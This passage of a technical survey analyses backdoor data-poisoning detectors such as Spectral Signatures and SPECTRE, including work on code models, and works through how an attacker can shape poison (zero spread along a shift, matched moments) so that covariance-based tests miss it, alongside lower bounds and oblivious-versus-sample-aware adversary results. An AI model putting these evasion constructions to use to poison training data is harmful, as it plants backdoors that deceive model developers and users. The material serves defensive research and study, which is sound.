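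These figures also depend heavily on class balance. Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison with one class twice as large as each of the other nine, and made the large class the attacker's target. Spectral Signatures then caught 55.6% of the BadNets poison, down from 93.1%. When the large class was 200 times the size of each of the others, the filter caught 0.1%.

SPECTRE is no longer the strongest detector. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, tested it on three image datasets with a ResNet-18, mostly at poison rates of 1% or 5%. They gave it the target class and the number of poisoned images, but it still caught a smaller share of the poisoned images on each dataset, averaged over the attacks, than their own detector did.

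The detector that Yang and colleagues propose caught more than 99.5% on average while flagging fewer than 2% of the clean images. It uses a small set of trusted images, 30 per class by default. For each training image, it finds the mixture of trusted feature vectors that comes closest to the image's own and subtracts it. It then fits the remainders in each class with

$$(1-\pi)\,N(0,I)+\pi\,N(u,I),$$

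where π is the share of shifted points and $u$ is their common shift. This is the average-case model itself, now serving as the defence's working assumption. The strongest result in this comparison therefore came from removing natural variation with trusted data and then looking for a common shift, without any attempt to cover every possible poison.

The poison fraction has to be measured within the class. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, relabelled 1%, 5% and 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set to a single class. The AUROC of Spectral Signatures, which is the probability that it scores a random poisoned image higher than a random clean one (0.5 for guessing), was 0.934 at 1%, 0.811 at 5% and 0.545 at 10%. The backdoor worked more than 90% of the time at every rate.

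The first drop is mostly a side effect of the scoring. Tamang ranks images within each class, so even a filter that put all the poison at the top of its class could reach only about 0.96, 0.85 and 0.78. The collapse at 10% has a different cause, which Tamang does not explain. It probably happens because 10% of the dataset is 5,000 images, so the poison makes up half of the target class. The class average then lies midway between the two groups, and clean and poisoned images have similar squared distances from it, however far apart the groups are. The lemma excludes this case because it requires ε < 1/2.

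The number of directions the filter examines also affects how well it works. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) tested Spectral Signatures on models trained on computer code and found the usual settings suboptimal in more than two thirds of attack scenarios. The filter worked best with more than ten eigenvectors at low poison rates and with three or fewer at high rates, probably because a small amount of poison produces a small spike, which can rank below many directions of natural variation.

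### Why people mistake one guarantee for another

Random-matrix theory, worst-case theory and the backdoor filters all use the top eigenvalue and eigenvector of a covariance matrix, but they lead to different conclusions. The figures below are for the running example.

| Result | Condition | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Detection threshold | Gaussian poison with a common shift longer than 2.6 | The largest sample eigenvalue stands out from noise |
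| Worst-case theorem | Stable clean data, and no direction of unusual variance | The mean is nearly right, whatever the poison |
| Spectral Signatures lemma | Both groups have limited variance, and their means are at least 11 apart | A cut along the top eigenvector separates most of the poison |

None of these results implies that a dataset with normal variance in every direction is free of poison. Nobody has proved a guarantee that combines "whatever the poison" from the second row with "separates most of the poison" from the third, though readers can easily combine them by mistake.

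The vocabulary encourages people to read these filters as worst-case defences. In worst-case theory, an "outlier" is any point the attacker controls, even one in the middle of the clean data, while in a backdoor filter it is a point with a high score. "Robust" in worst-case theory describes an estimator whose error stays bounded for every corruption within the budget, but experimental papers often use it to mean only that a method did well against several attacks. SPECTRE contains an estimator that is robust in the worst-case sense, but this does not make the whole detector robust in that sense. "Spectral" refers to eigenvalues in all of these fields and does not imply a guarantee.

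Some of the original wording also makes it easy to read the filter as a worst-case defence. Tran and colleagues announce "a new connection to recent techniques developed for robust statistics" and describe the poison as "adversarially added". Both descriptions are accurate, but the lemma restricts what the adversary may add. Their abstract calls spectral signatures a property of "all known backdoor attacks", which covers only the attacks known in 2018. A worst-case theorem would also have to cover attacks not yet invented.

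Several authors state the limits of their evidence. Hayase and colleagues describe SPECTRE as successful "in all regimes we tested on". Tamang writes that tests on artificially poisoned benchmarks do not establish performance against "adversarially optimized poisoning". Lin and colleagues offer a detector with a mathematical certificate for sufficiently large triggers, but "do not claim absolute security against all adaptive or out-of-scope attacks".

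*Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* uses the term "Huber contamination" more narrowly than Huber did. Its theorem justifying SPECTRE assumes that the clean data and the poison are both Gaussian. The mixture has Huber's form, $(1-\varepsilon)D+\varepsilon Q$, but Huber's attacker may choose any $Q$, while the theorem covers only a Gaussian $Q$ far from the clean data.

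## What an attacker's choice of distribution does to a detection threshold

The theorem behind SPECTRE and the detection threshold of 2.6 both assume that the poison is Gaussian. An attacker can remove the spike from the covariance matrix by changing only the shape of the poison's distribution. The poison's average position stays the same, so it still moves the data's mean just as far.

### The same shift without the spike

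Suppose the clean points have distribution $N(0,1)$ along some direction $v$. In the other 511 directions every point, clean or poisoned, is standard Gaussian noise. If the poison has mean $m$ and variance $s^2$ along $v$, the variance of the whole dataset along $v$ is

$$(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon s^2+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)m^2 .$$

Let ε = 0.05, and compare two attackers who both choose $m = 1.026$, which moves the mean by 0.051.

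The first attacker draws the poison from $N(1.026, 1)$. This raises the variance along $v$ to 1.05, a spike of strength 0.05. The largest sample eigenvalue separates from the noise eigenvalues once $\sqrt{d/n}$ falls below 0.05, which takes about 205,000 points in 512 dimensions.

The second attacker gives every poisoned point the same coordinate, 1.026, so $s^2 = 0$. The clean points contribute 0.95 to the variance and the gap between the two groups contributes 0.05, for a total of 1. The covariance matrix is the identity, as it would be without poison, so no test based on the covariance can detect the attack at any sample size.

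The poisoned points have no spread along $v$, and their shift adds exactly the variance that is missing. The attacker doesn't need to give every poisoned point the same coordinate, which might look suspicious. With a standard deviation of 0.1 along $v$, the attacker can still hide a mean shift of 0.0510, compared with 0.0513 for no spread. Mean-shift contamination rules out both versions because it requires $s^2 \ge 1$, so every shift raises the variance. A real attacker would also have to find images whose learned features agree closely along one direction and vary normally along the others, which is harder than choosing the feature values directly.

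In a finite sample, both attackers can move the mean further, since noise hides any spike weaker than $\sqrt{d/n}$. The table shows how far each can move it while keeping the spike at or below the detection threshold.

| Number of points | Sampling error of the mean | Gaussian poison | Poison with no spread along $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.32 | 0.130 | 0.140 |
| 204,800 | 0.05 | 0.051 | 0.073 |
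| 5 million | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.056 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 0.051 |

With 5,000 points, the better shape increases the shift an attacker can hide by less than a tenth, so the Gaussian formula is a good approximation even for this attacker. As the dataset grows, the shift that Gaussian poison can hide falls to zero, while an attacker using the better shape can always hide a shift of 0.051.

This agrees with the worst-case theorem. A Huber attacker who keeps the variance at or below $1+\lambda$ can move the mean by at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon(\lambda+\varepsilon)/(1-\varepsilon)}$. At $\lambda = 0$ this bound is $\varepsilon/\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$, so the hidden shift is of order $\varepsilon$.

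An attacker who can also delete the tails of the clean data can hide a shift of 0.12 instead of 0.051. For small ε, this larger shift is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, the same order as the filter's error under strong contamination.

### Matching more moments

Besides the covariance, the defender could check the third central moment along $v$, which is −0.10 with all the poison at 1.026 but zero for a Gaussian. The attacker can make this moment zero by putting 94.4% of the poison at 0.648 and the other 5.6% at 3.372. The mixture then has the same first three moments as $N(0.04, 1)$, but the mean shifts by 0.040 instead of 0.051. The lowest moment that differs from the Gaussian's is the fourth central moment, which is 3.21 instead of 3.

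A defender who knew $v$ could plot the data along it and see the poison immediately. Without $v$, the defender has to search through the moments of all 512 features. There are about 131,000 distinct second moments, 22.5 million third moments and 2.9 billion fourth moments. The sampling errors in so many estimates can easily hide a small difference in one unknown direction.

Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, proved a general theorem about this difficulty. A statistical query (SQ) algorithm submits a bounded function of one data point and receives the function's average over the distribution, with an error of up to some tolerance τ. It has no access to individual data points. Simulating one answer takes about $1/\tau^2$ samples. Many standard methods fit this description, including spectral methods,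 moment methods and the usual algorithm for fitting mixtures.

Their hard case is a dataset that follows a known non-Gaussian distribution $A$ along a hidden direction and is standard Gaussian in all others. Finding the direction is called non-Gaussian component analysis. The argument has three steps:

1. A high-dimensional space contains exponentially many directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another. In 512 dimensions, two random directions typically have an inner product of about $1/\sqrt{512} = 0.044$.
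2. If $A$ has the same first $m$ moments as a Gaussian, the datasets hidden along $v$ and $v'$ have a correlation of order $(v\cdot v')^{m+1}$, measured relative to pure noise. In an expansion of $A$ in Hermite polynomials, matching the moments removes the terms of degree 1 to $m$, and the angle between the two directions shrinks a term of degree $i$ by $(v\cdot v')^i$.
3. A query that helps to find one hidden direction is therefore almost useless for the others. The algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or a very small tolerance.

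The second step suggests that an efficient algorithm needs about $d^{(m+1)/2}$ samples when the first $m$ moments match, ignoring constants and the size of the first mismatch. If only the mean matches, this is $d$, which is how the detection threshold scales at a fixed spike strength. Matching the variance as well raises it to $d^{3/2}$, or about 11,600 for 512 features, and matching three moments raises it to $d^2$, or about 262,000. The detection threshold therefore corresponds to the easiest of these cases, and an attacker can make detection harder by matching more moments.

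### What the lower bounds imply for estimation

For estimating the mean of a Gaussian, Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the filter's error of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ is essentially the best a polynomial-time SQ algorithm can achieve when the attacker can both add and remove probability mass. This result does not hold under Huber contamination, where an efficient algorithm achieves error of order $\varepsilon$. The example above suggests that this is because an attacker who cannot remove mass can hide only a shift of order $\varepsilon$, even from the covariance.

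The bounds limit only running time, so an SQ algorithm with exponential running time can still solve these problems with close to the minimum number of samples. The bounds do not depend on any unproven conjecture, because they count the queries that any SQ algorithm must make.

Estimating a covariance matrix is harder. About $d$ samples contain enough information to estimate the variance in every direction to within a constant factor, but an efficient SQ algorithm needs nearly $d^2$, even against Huber's attacker. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) describes a similar requirement of order $d^2$ for robust regression, also based on matching three moments.

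The strength of this computational barrier depends on the poison fraction $\varepsilon$. Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues (2024), in *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications*, give an efficient algorithm that estimates the variance in every direction to within 10% under strong contamination. With $d$ features, it needs slightly more than $\varepsilon^2d^2+d$ samples, which nearly matches the lower bounds. Earlier algorithms needed about $\varepsilon d^2$. For 512 features and 5% poison, ignoring constants, the new algorithm needs about 1,200 samples and the earlier ones about 13,000. The running example has 5,000 points, so the barrier may not affect it, although the theorem requires $\varepsilon$ to be below a small unspecified constant.

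If the defender doesn't know the poison fraction $\varepsilon$, efficient algorithms can still estimate the mean to within about $\sqrt{d/n}+\varepsilon$, but the defender cannot learn from them how accurate the estimate is. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies regions that must contain the true mean with high probability for any poison fraction up to 5%. Even when the data are clean, the width of the best such region shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{\log(n/d)}$. Ignoring constants, a width of 0.2 in 512 dimensions would require about 37 trillion data points.

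A Gaussian with the wrong mean, plus suitable poison, can look almost exactly like a clean Gaussian with a different mean. The two differ only far out in the tail, where there are few points. Limits on computation make the problem harder. To reach a width of $1/\sqrt{m}$, a statistical query (SQ) algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or a tolerance that takes $d^{\Omega(m)}$ samples to simulate, where Ω hides a constant factor.

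### Evidence from low-degree polynomials

A second kind of evidence covers algorithms that use several data points together. These tests compute a polynomial of degree at most $k$ in all the entries of the dataset. The polynomial's advantage is the difference between its averages on the two kinds of dataset, divided by its standard deviation on pure noise. If the best polynomial's advantage stays bounded as the dataset grows, researchers take this as evidence that no efficient algorithm can tell the two kinds of dataset apart. The framework covers the top eigenvalue, because polynomials of degree about $\log d$ approximate it well.

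Low-degree hardness is weaker than a proof that the problem is computationally hard. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) notes that no formal conjecture yet gives concrete conditions under which the first implies the second, but it calls the low-degree method "remarkably predictive" for problems without algebraic structure.

Jia and Vijayaraghavan (2026), in *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery*, found a natural exception to the low-degree method's predictions. In their problem, a small share of the points lies on a line through the origin, or at the origin, and the rest are distributed so that the overall low-order moments exactly match those of the null distribution. In the version with points at the origin, the best polynomial's advantage stays bounded even at degrees that grow like a power of the dimension. Yet a simple algorithm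 solves the problem by checking whether a few points lie unusually close to a common line or to the origin, and it still works if an adversary perturbs every point slightly.

A defender should therefore look for near-duplicates as well as unusual moments. This check would catch an attacker who uploads almost identical images, but probably not the one in the example above, whose poison points agree along only one direction out of 512. Jia and Vijayaraghavan cite earlier low-degree and SQ evidence that such structure, in which the points lie in a subspace with one dimension fewer than the whole space, is hard to find.

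### When the spike is the clean signal

Most work on spiked models treats the spike as signal rather than poison. In principal component analysis (PCA), clean points come from $N(0, I+\rho vv^\top)$, and the statistician wants to find $v$, the direction in which the clean data vary most. Robust PCA adds an attacker who makes $v$ harder to find by arbitrarily corrupting a fraction ε of the points.

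In this second use of "spiked model", a theorem that the spike remains recoverable under adversarial corruption means that the attacker cannot hide the *clean* direction. It does not guarantee that a spike caused by the poison remains detectable whatever form the attacker gives it, and the example with no spread is a counterexample. A robust PCA algorithm is designed to ignore directions that the poison creates. Gaussian poison centred at 1.026 and a clean signal with ρ = 0.05 give exactly the same covariance matrix, so the covariance cannot separate the two cases.

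The attacker can also do the reverse and erase a clean signal. Replacing a random 5% of the points with ones whose coordinate along $v$ is zero lowers the variance in that direction from $1+\rho$ to $0.95(1+\rho)$. If $\rho$ is about 0.053, the variance becomes 1 and the signal vanishes from the covariance, however large the dataset is. Without corruption, the threshold $\sqrt{d/n}$ would fall to zero as the dataset grew.

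Chen, Gao and Ren (2017), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, proved that the best possible squared error in estimating a covariance matrix, in the worst direction, is of order

$$\max\!\left(\frac{d}{n},\;\varepsilon^2\right).$$

The first term is ordinary sampling error. The second is the poison's contribution, which more data cannot reduce. For estimating a spike direction with at most $s$ non-zero entries, the corresponding rate is

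$$\max\!\left(\frac{s\log(ed/s)}{n\rho^2},\;\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\rho^2}\right),$$

so what matters is the strength of the poison relative to the signal. A signal with ρ = 1 loses almost nothing to 5% poison, while one with ρ = 0.05 may be impossible to find. The estimator that achieves these rates is impractical beyond about ten dimensions.

Efficient algorithms come close to this limit. Li (2017), in *Robust Sparse Estimation Tasks in High Dimensions*, showed that a sparse spike is detectable under strong contamination if ρ exceeds ε by a logarithmic factor. Under Huber contamination, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2024) achieve an error of order ε/ρ for ρ between about $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and 1. They start from a rough estimate of $v$ and select points whose coordinates along it are close to each other. In the perpendicular directions, the mean of the selected clean points is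 proportional to the error of the rough estimate, so an accurate robust estimate of that mean corrects the direction.

### Which thresholds survive corruption

Even a few bad points can pull the ordinary top eigenvector away from the true signal. In a 5,000-point dataset, a single point at distance 100 adds 2 to the variance along its direction, enough to outweigh a clean signal with ρ = 1. Discarding distant points stops this attack, but not one whose bad points are about as far out as the clean ones.

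An adversary can also change every entry of the data slightly instead of changing a few points completely, which could model rounding or image compression that the adversary controls. In *Sparse PCA*, d'Orsi, Kothari and colleagues (2020) studied which methods for finding a sparse spike withstand such changes. When there are more dimensions than points, changes of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ per entry, up to logarithmic factors, can make the leading direction found by the standard spectral method almost unrelated to the true one.

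A semidefinite program withstands much larger changes. It optimises over a larger set of matrices instead of searching over sparse directions, which makes the problem efficient to solve. It also certifies an upper bound on the variance of the noise along any sparse direction. Small changes to the data barely affect that bound, though they can easily change which eigenvector has the largest eigenvalue.

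*Sparse PCA Beyond Covariance Thresholding* (Novikov, 2023) compares the signal strength that different algorithms need. The table evaluates the formulas for 5,000 points in 512 dimensions and a spike direction with four non-zero entries, with constants set to 1. The last column covers small adversarial changes to every entry of the data.

| Algorithm | Required spike strength | In this example | Polynomial time? | Withstands small changes? |
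|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvector | $\sqrt{d/n}$ | 0.32 | Yes | No |
| Covariance thresholding, which sets small covariances to zero | $\frac{s}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\log(2+d/s^2)}$ | 0.11 | Yes | No |
| Semidefinite program | The same, up to constants | 0.11 | Yes | Yes |
| Exhaustive search | $\sqrt{\frac{s}{n}\log(ed/s)}$ | 0.07 | No, exponential in $s$ | Yes |

All four rows describe the same clean data, so the familiar threshold of 0.32 is a limit of the top eigenvector, not of the data. An attacker can also affect two algorithms with the same threshold very differently. However, d'Orsi and colleagues give low-degree evidence that, when there are far more dimensions than points, any efficient robust method needs a stronger signal than the fragile spectral method does.

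Approximate message passing is a faster alternative that exploits what the statistician knows about the spike. It repeatedly multiplies a guess by the data matrix and then adjusts each entry, for example by setting negative entries to zero if the spike has none. Ivkov and Schramm (*Easy, robust approximate message passing for planted spike models*, 2026) made it robust when the data matrix is symmetric and consists of noise plus a spike of strength λ. Without corruption, the top eigenvector carries information about the spike when λ exceeds 1, but an attacker can redirect it by adding a huge number to one diagonal entry. Their algorithm first removes excessively large eigenvalues and computes a robust starting guess. Message passing then runs unchanged, and its output stays within a relative error of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of its output on clean data, up to logarithmic and model-dependent factors.

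For the starting guess, the guaranteed squared overlap with the clean top eigenvector is

$$1-C\,\varepsilon\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\frac{\tilde\lambda}{\tilde\lambda-2}\right)^{3},\qquad \tilde\lambda=\lambda+\tfrac1\lambda ,$$

where $C$ depends on the distribution of the spike's entries. The last factor is 125 at λ = 2 and grows without limit as λ approaches 1. With $C$ = 1 and λ = 2, the guarantee is only informative when ε is below about 0.1%.

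The attacker in this model is also weaker than a data poisoner. It chooses a fraction ε of the rows and the matching columns, but can change only the entries where those rows and columns cross. If the matrix recorded similarities between data points, poisoning a point would change its whole row and column.

Community detection gives a clearer example of a threshold that remains the same under attack. In the stochastic block model, a random graph has hidden groups, and the chance of a link between two nodes depends on their groups. Efficient algorithms can recover some of the group structure when the signal is above the Kesten–Stigum threshold. Common spectral methods, however, fail when an attacker adds a few small, densely connected clusters.

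Stephan and Massoulié (*Robustness of spectral methods for community detection*, 2018) fixed this, at the same threshold, by using the distances between members of the network. But their proof allows changes to at most about $n^{1/12}$ members, or roughly three in a network of a million. Mohanty, Raghavendra and Wu (*Robust recovery for stochastic block models, simplified and generalized*, 2024) also reach the threshold, and their algorithm tolerates a number of added or deleted links proportional to $n$, though the constant of proportionality depends on the model's parameters and may be small.

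Mohanty and colleagues recount an earlier result about an adversary who may only add links within groups and remove links between them. These changes raise the signal needed to recover the groups, even though they seem to make the groups easier to find. The threshold rises because the graph no longer follows the distribution that the best algorithms rely on.

A detection threshold therefore depends on both the poisoning model and the detection algorithm. In the running example, the top-eigenvalue test has a threshold of 2.6 against Gaussian poison and 2.8 against poison with no spread along the shift. With unlimited data, the first threshold falls to zero, but the second falls only to 1.03.

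## Whether it matters that the attacker sees the clean data

An attacker who hides a mean shift by giving the poison no spread needs to know only the clean distribution and the defender's test, not the clean sample. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* asks whether seeing the clean sample first would help such an attacker. If an algorithm works against attackers who must choose their poison before the clean sample is drawn, is there always an algorithm that works about as well against attackers with the same budget who choose it after seeing the sample?

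The second algorithm sometimes has to differ from the first. Suppose the data are 5,000 fair coin flips, and an algorithm accepts them if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. If the attacker has to choose a distribution in advance, say by biasing 5% of the flips, the chance of acceptance stays near 1%. But an attacker who sees the flips can make the algorithm accept every time, because changing at most 50 of them is always enough to reach a multiple of 100.

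Statistical query algorithms, which use only averages over the data, need no such change. With enough data, any averages that a sample-aware attacker can produce are close to those an oblivious attacker could have produced. This result applies widely because, according to the paper, every provably robust algorithm known in 2022 fit this form. The paper also proves that the two kinds of attacker are equivalent for all algorithms when the attacker can only add points, and conjectures that the same holds for other kinds of corruption. Blanc and Valiant proved the general version in 2024.

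### Running the algorithm on a random subsample

In the conversion, the defender collects m points instead of n, the attacker inspects and corrupts them, and the defender then runs the original algorithm on n of them chosen at random. In the coin example, an attacker who sees a million flips can control the overall share of heads but not how many heads land in the random 5,000, so the chance of acceptance goes back to about 1%.

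For any yes-or-no test of the algorithm's output, compare the highest probability of "yes" that each kind of attacker can achieve. Blanc and Valiant show that the two probabilities differ by at most δ if

$$m = O\!\left(\frac{n^4(\ln D)^2}{\delta^4}\right).$$

Here $D$ is the number of values the attacker can give a particular point, including its original value. An attacker who can only delete points has $D = 2$, as does one who can only flip a binary label.

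Some sample-aware attackers can't be imitated by any single oblivious attacker, and the proof has to account for this. Suppose the data are fair coin flips again, but the attacker can change half of them. After looking, the attacker can make the whole dataset heads or tails, whichever takes fewer changes. Two flips drawn from the result always agree, and they are heads half the time, which is impossible for independent draws from one fixed distribution. But an oblivious attacker who first tosses a private coin, then commits to "all heads" or "all tails", produces exactly the same data. Private randomness gives the attacker no extra power, because at least one of the options does as well as their average. It is therefore enough to show that a mixture of oblivious attacks can imitate any subsampled attack.

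Blanc and Valiant build the mixture by revealing k randomly chosen points of the corrupted dataset. Once k is about $n^2\ln D/\delta^2$, the n points in the subsample are nearly independent given the revealed points. But conditioning on these points may make the remaining data look like a corruption that exceeds the oblivious attacker's budget. The resulting error is roughly $n\sqrt{k\ln D/m}$, and making it smaller than δ requires m to be about $n^2 k\ln D/\delta^2$. Substituting for k gives the formula above.

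The theorem requires a very large number of samples. For n = 1,000, the factor $n^4$ alone is $10^{12}$. With δ = 0.1 and the hidden constant set to 1, the requirement is about $5\times10^{15}$ samples against an attacker who only deletes points. Against an attacker who adds points with 512 features, it is about $10^{21}$, using Blanc and Valiant's suggestion to think of $D$ as roughly $2^d$. CIFAR-10, by comparison, has 50,000 training images. The theorem establishes that seeing the data gives at most a polynomial advantage, but its guarantee is unusable on datasets of ordinary size.

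For some tasks, defending against an attacker who sees the sample requires polynomially more data than defending against an oblivious one. Suppose a defender wants to know how many equally likely values a distribution has, and the answer is a million. Among 5,000 draws, about 12 pairs match, and the defender can estimate the answer from the number of matches. An attacker who sees the sample can delete one point from each matching pair, so that the remaining points look like draws from a distribution with a billion values. An oblivious attacker can only delete part of the distribution, which makes matches more common. Blanc and Valiant use this idea to prove that for some tasks the required sample size rises from n to about $n^2$, so the exponent in the best general conversion lies between 2 and 4.

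### Testing whether the mean is zero

The duplicates example is rather artificial, but Canonne and colleagues found a gap in a standard problem. The clean data come from a Gaussian with identity covariance, and the defender wants to know whether its mean is zero or has length at least α. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the smallest sufficient sample sizes are

$$\text{oblivious:}\quad \max\!\left(\frac{\sqrt d}{\alpha^2},\ \frac{d\varepsilon^3}{\alpha^4},\ \min\!\Big(\frac{d^{2/3}\varepsilon^{2/3}}{\alpha^{8/3}},\ \frac{d\varepsilon}{\alpha^2}\Big)\right)$$

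$$\text{sample-aware:}\quad \max\!\left(\frac{\sqrt d}{\alpha^2},\ \frac{d\varepsilon^2}{\alpha^4}\right).$$

Both formulas assume that ε is well below α. The table gives their values for $d = 10^6$, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, with constants set to 1.

| Task | Points needed |
|---|---|
| Test the mean, no poison | 100,000 |
| Test the mean, oblivious attacker | 220,000 |
| Test the mean, sample-aware attacker | 1,000,000 |
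| Estimate the mean to within 0.1, either attacker | 100,000,000 |

Estimation is so much more expensive that the difference between the attackers disappears in it.

The simplest test adds up all the points and checks whether the sum is longer than noise would make it. Let $G$ be the sum of the clean points and $B$ the sum of the poisoned ones. Then

$$\|G+B\|^2=\|G\|^2+2\,G\cdot B+\|B\|^2,$$

and a true mean of length α adds about $\alpha^2n^2$ to the first term. An attacker who knows the direction of $G$ can give every poisoned point a small component along it. A component of about 1 is no larger than an ordinary clean point might have. These components add up to εn, and $G$ has length about $\sqrt{nd}$, so $G\cdot B$ reaches about $\varepsilon n\sqrt{nd}$. The signal exceeds this only when n is larger than $d\varepsilon^2/\alpha^4$, which is the second term in the sample-aware formula.

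An oblivious attacker must choose $B$ before $G$ exists, so in a million dimensions the cosine of the angle between them is about 0.001 in size. With 220,000 points, a true mean of length 0.1 adds about $4.8\times10^8$ to the squared length. For the sample-aware attacker, the cross term $2\,G\cdot B$ is about $2\times10^9$, large enough to hide the mean's contribution. For an oblivious attacker whose points look individually normal, it is only about $4\times10^7$.

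Canonne and colleagues show that an attacker who sees the clean data forces the defender to use the larger sample even when the attacker can only add points, so the gap doesn't depend on being able to delete clean ones.

In the running example, with d = 512, ε = 0.05 and a mean of length 0.1, the formulas give required sample sizes of about 2,600 points against an oblivious attacker and 12,800 against a sample-aware one. Taken at face value, 5,000 points would be enough against the oblivious attacker but not the sample-aware one. However, these figures are only suggestive, because the theorem assumes that ε is much smaller than α, and here it is half of α.

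### Efficient tests lose the advantage

To exploit the attacker's ignorance, the defender has to keep the clean and poisoned points independent of each other. An ordinary filter destroys this independence, because the clean points it removes depend on where the poison is. Canonne and colleagues avoid the problem by splitting the data in two. They use one half to choose suspicious directions, then remove a point from the other half only if it lies so far out along one of those directions that hardly any clean point would lie there. Choosing the directions requires an exponential-time search for groups of points whose sums are unusually long or well aligned.

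They also give a quadratic-time test that withstands the sample-aware attacker with about $d\varepsilon^2/\alpha^4$ points, or a million in the example. Their low-degree lower bound suggests that no efficient test can use substantially fewer, even against Huber's attacker, who is weaker still. Low-degree evidence can mislead, but an independent argument by Brennan and Bresler, based on the presumed difficulty of finding a hidden group of mutually linked nodes in a random network, supports the same conclusion.

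The detection threshold for a spike helps explain the figure of a million. Suppose the clean mean is 0.1 along some direction $v$. A Huber attacker can centre the 1% of poison about 10 away on the opposite side, so the overall mean is zero. In a million dimensions those points aren't noticeably longer than the rest, and the only simple trace is extra variance along $v$, a spike of strength about $\alpha^2/\varepsilon = 1$. A spike of strength $\ell$ shows up in the top eigenvalue once $n$ exceeds $d/\ell^2$, which here is $d\varepsilon^2/\alpha^4$, or a million points. The exponential-time test needs fewer points because it can search directly for a group that shares a direction.

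Hiding the clean data therefore doesn't help an efficient defender in this problem, because an attacker who can't see the data can still force the larger sample size by choosing the right distribution in advance.

### Where the gap closes and where it becomes infinite

In a simpler testing problem, seeing the clean data gives the attacker almost no advantage. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) assumes that the defender knows two candidate distributions exactly and must decide which one produced the data. Up to a constant factor, the number of data points the defender needs against a sample-aware attacker with budget ε lies between the numbers needed against oblivious attackers with budgets 0.99ε and 1.01ε. The 1% margin can be replaced by any other, but the constant grows as the margin shrinks.

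Seeing the clean data helps an attacker little when the best test gives each point a score within a fixed range and adds up the scores. The most harmful change to a point moves its score from one end of the range to the other, and the harm doesn't depend on the other points. An oblivious attacker can therefore plan these changes in advance and, with a slightly larger budget, will very probably make as many as the sample-aware attacker. When the defender tests for a mean in an unknown direction, however, the most harmful place for the poison depends on the sum of the clean points, which only the sample-aware attacker can see.

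An attacker who sees the clean data may still force a polynomially larger sample than an oblivious attacker with exactly the same budget. Vallinayagam and colleagues found pairs of distributions for which a tiny increase in ε raises the required sample size by a polynomial factor, even against an oblivious attacker. Their result is compatible with Blanc and Valiant's theorem, which compares attackers with the same budget and allows a polynomial increase in the sample.

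In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025), the learner knows that the clean distribution belongs to some class and, given enough data, must estimate it with an error of at most a constant times the poison fraction. Earlier work by Ben-David and colleagues showed that if a class can be learned without poison, it can also be learned when an oblivious attacker adds points. Lechner and colleagues construct a class that can be learned without poison but not when a sample-aware attacker adds points, however much data the learner has. Their attacker reverses a method that makes samples from two different distributions look alike by deleting points. Instead of deleting the points that distinguish one sample, the attacker adds similar points to the other.

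This does not contradict the equivalence theorem, because the theorem's bound contains $\ln D$. The distributions in this class have no limit on the number of values they can take, so $D$ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. Lechner and colleagues call the problem "somewhat contrived". Image features stored with a fixed number of bits have a finite but very large $D$.

Some gaps that seem to arise because the attacker sees the data have a different cause. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares two attackers who try to mislead a classifier. One can corrupt only a random subset of the examples, while the other sees all the examples and chooses which to corrupt. If the learner must handle any distribution of inputs, an efficient algorithm that withstands the first attacker can be converted into one that withstands the second,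 with a somewhat larger error. The proof uses the equivalence theorem.

If the input distribution is fixed and known, the second attacker can be far more dangerous. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, for any factor $r$ there is a problem that an efficient algorithm can solve when the first attacker corrupts a fraction η of the data, but on which no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy when the second attacker corrupts a fraction η/r. By the equivalence theorem, the first attacker is equivalent to Huber's, who only adds points, and the second to an oblivious attacker who can also remove a chosen part of the clean distribution. The gap therefore comes from the power to remove chosen examples, which an attacker can have without seeing the sample.

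### Equivalence does not extend to the average-case model

The equivalence theorem concerns when the attacker chooses the distribution of the poison, whereas the average-case model limits which distributions the attacker can choose. So a guarantee for random poison need not carry over to real attackers after subsampling, even if they gain little by seeing the clean data.

In the theorem, even the oblivious attacker knows the defence and can choose any distribution within the budget. Subsampling can extend a defence's guarantee to sample-aware attackers only if the defence withstands all of those choices. The test for a large top eigenvalue does not withstand them all, because poison with no spread along its shift can evade it. The theorem also implies that an algorithm that fails against some oblivious attack will, after subsampling, fail against a sample-aware attack.

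Subsampling makes the top-eigenvalue test less sensitive. If the defender in the running example keeps 1,000 of the 5,000 points, the shortest detectable Gaussian shift rises from 2.6 to 3.9, and the typical sampling error of the mean rises from 0.32 to 0.72.

Iverson, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity*, separate the effects of choosing the distribution and seeing the data. They measure how far an estimate of a Gaussian mean moves when someone changes a fraction ε of the points. For any estimator with the best possible error on clean data, the movement can be at least of order

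$$\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon d}{n}},$$

which is 0.05 + 0.07 in the running example, ignoring constants. The second term needs no malice at all. It appears even if someone replaces randomly chosen points with fresh clean ones. Under that kind of change, the ordinary sample mean avoids the first term.

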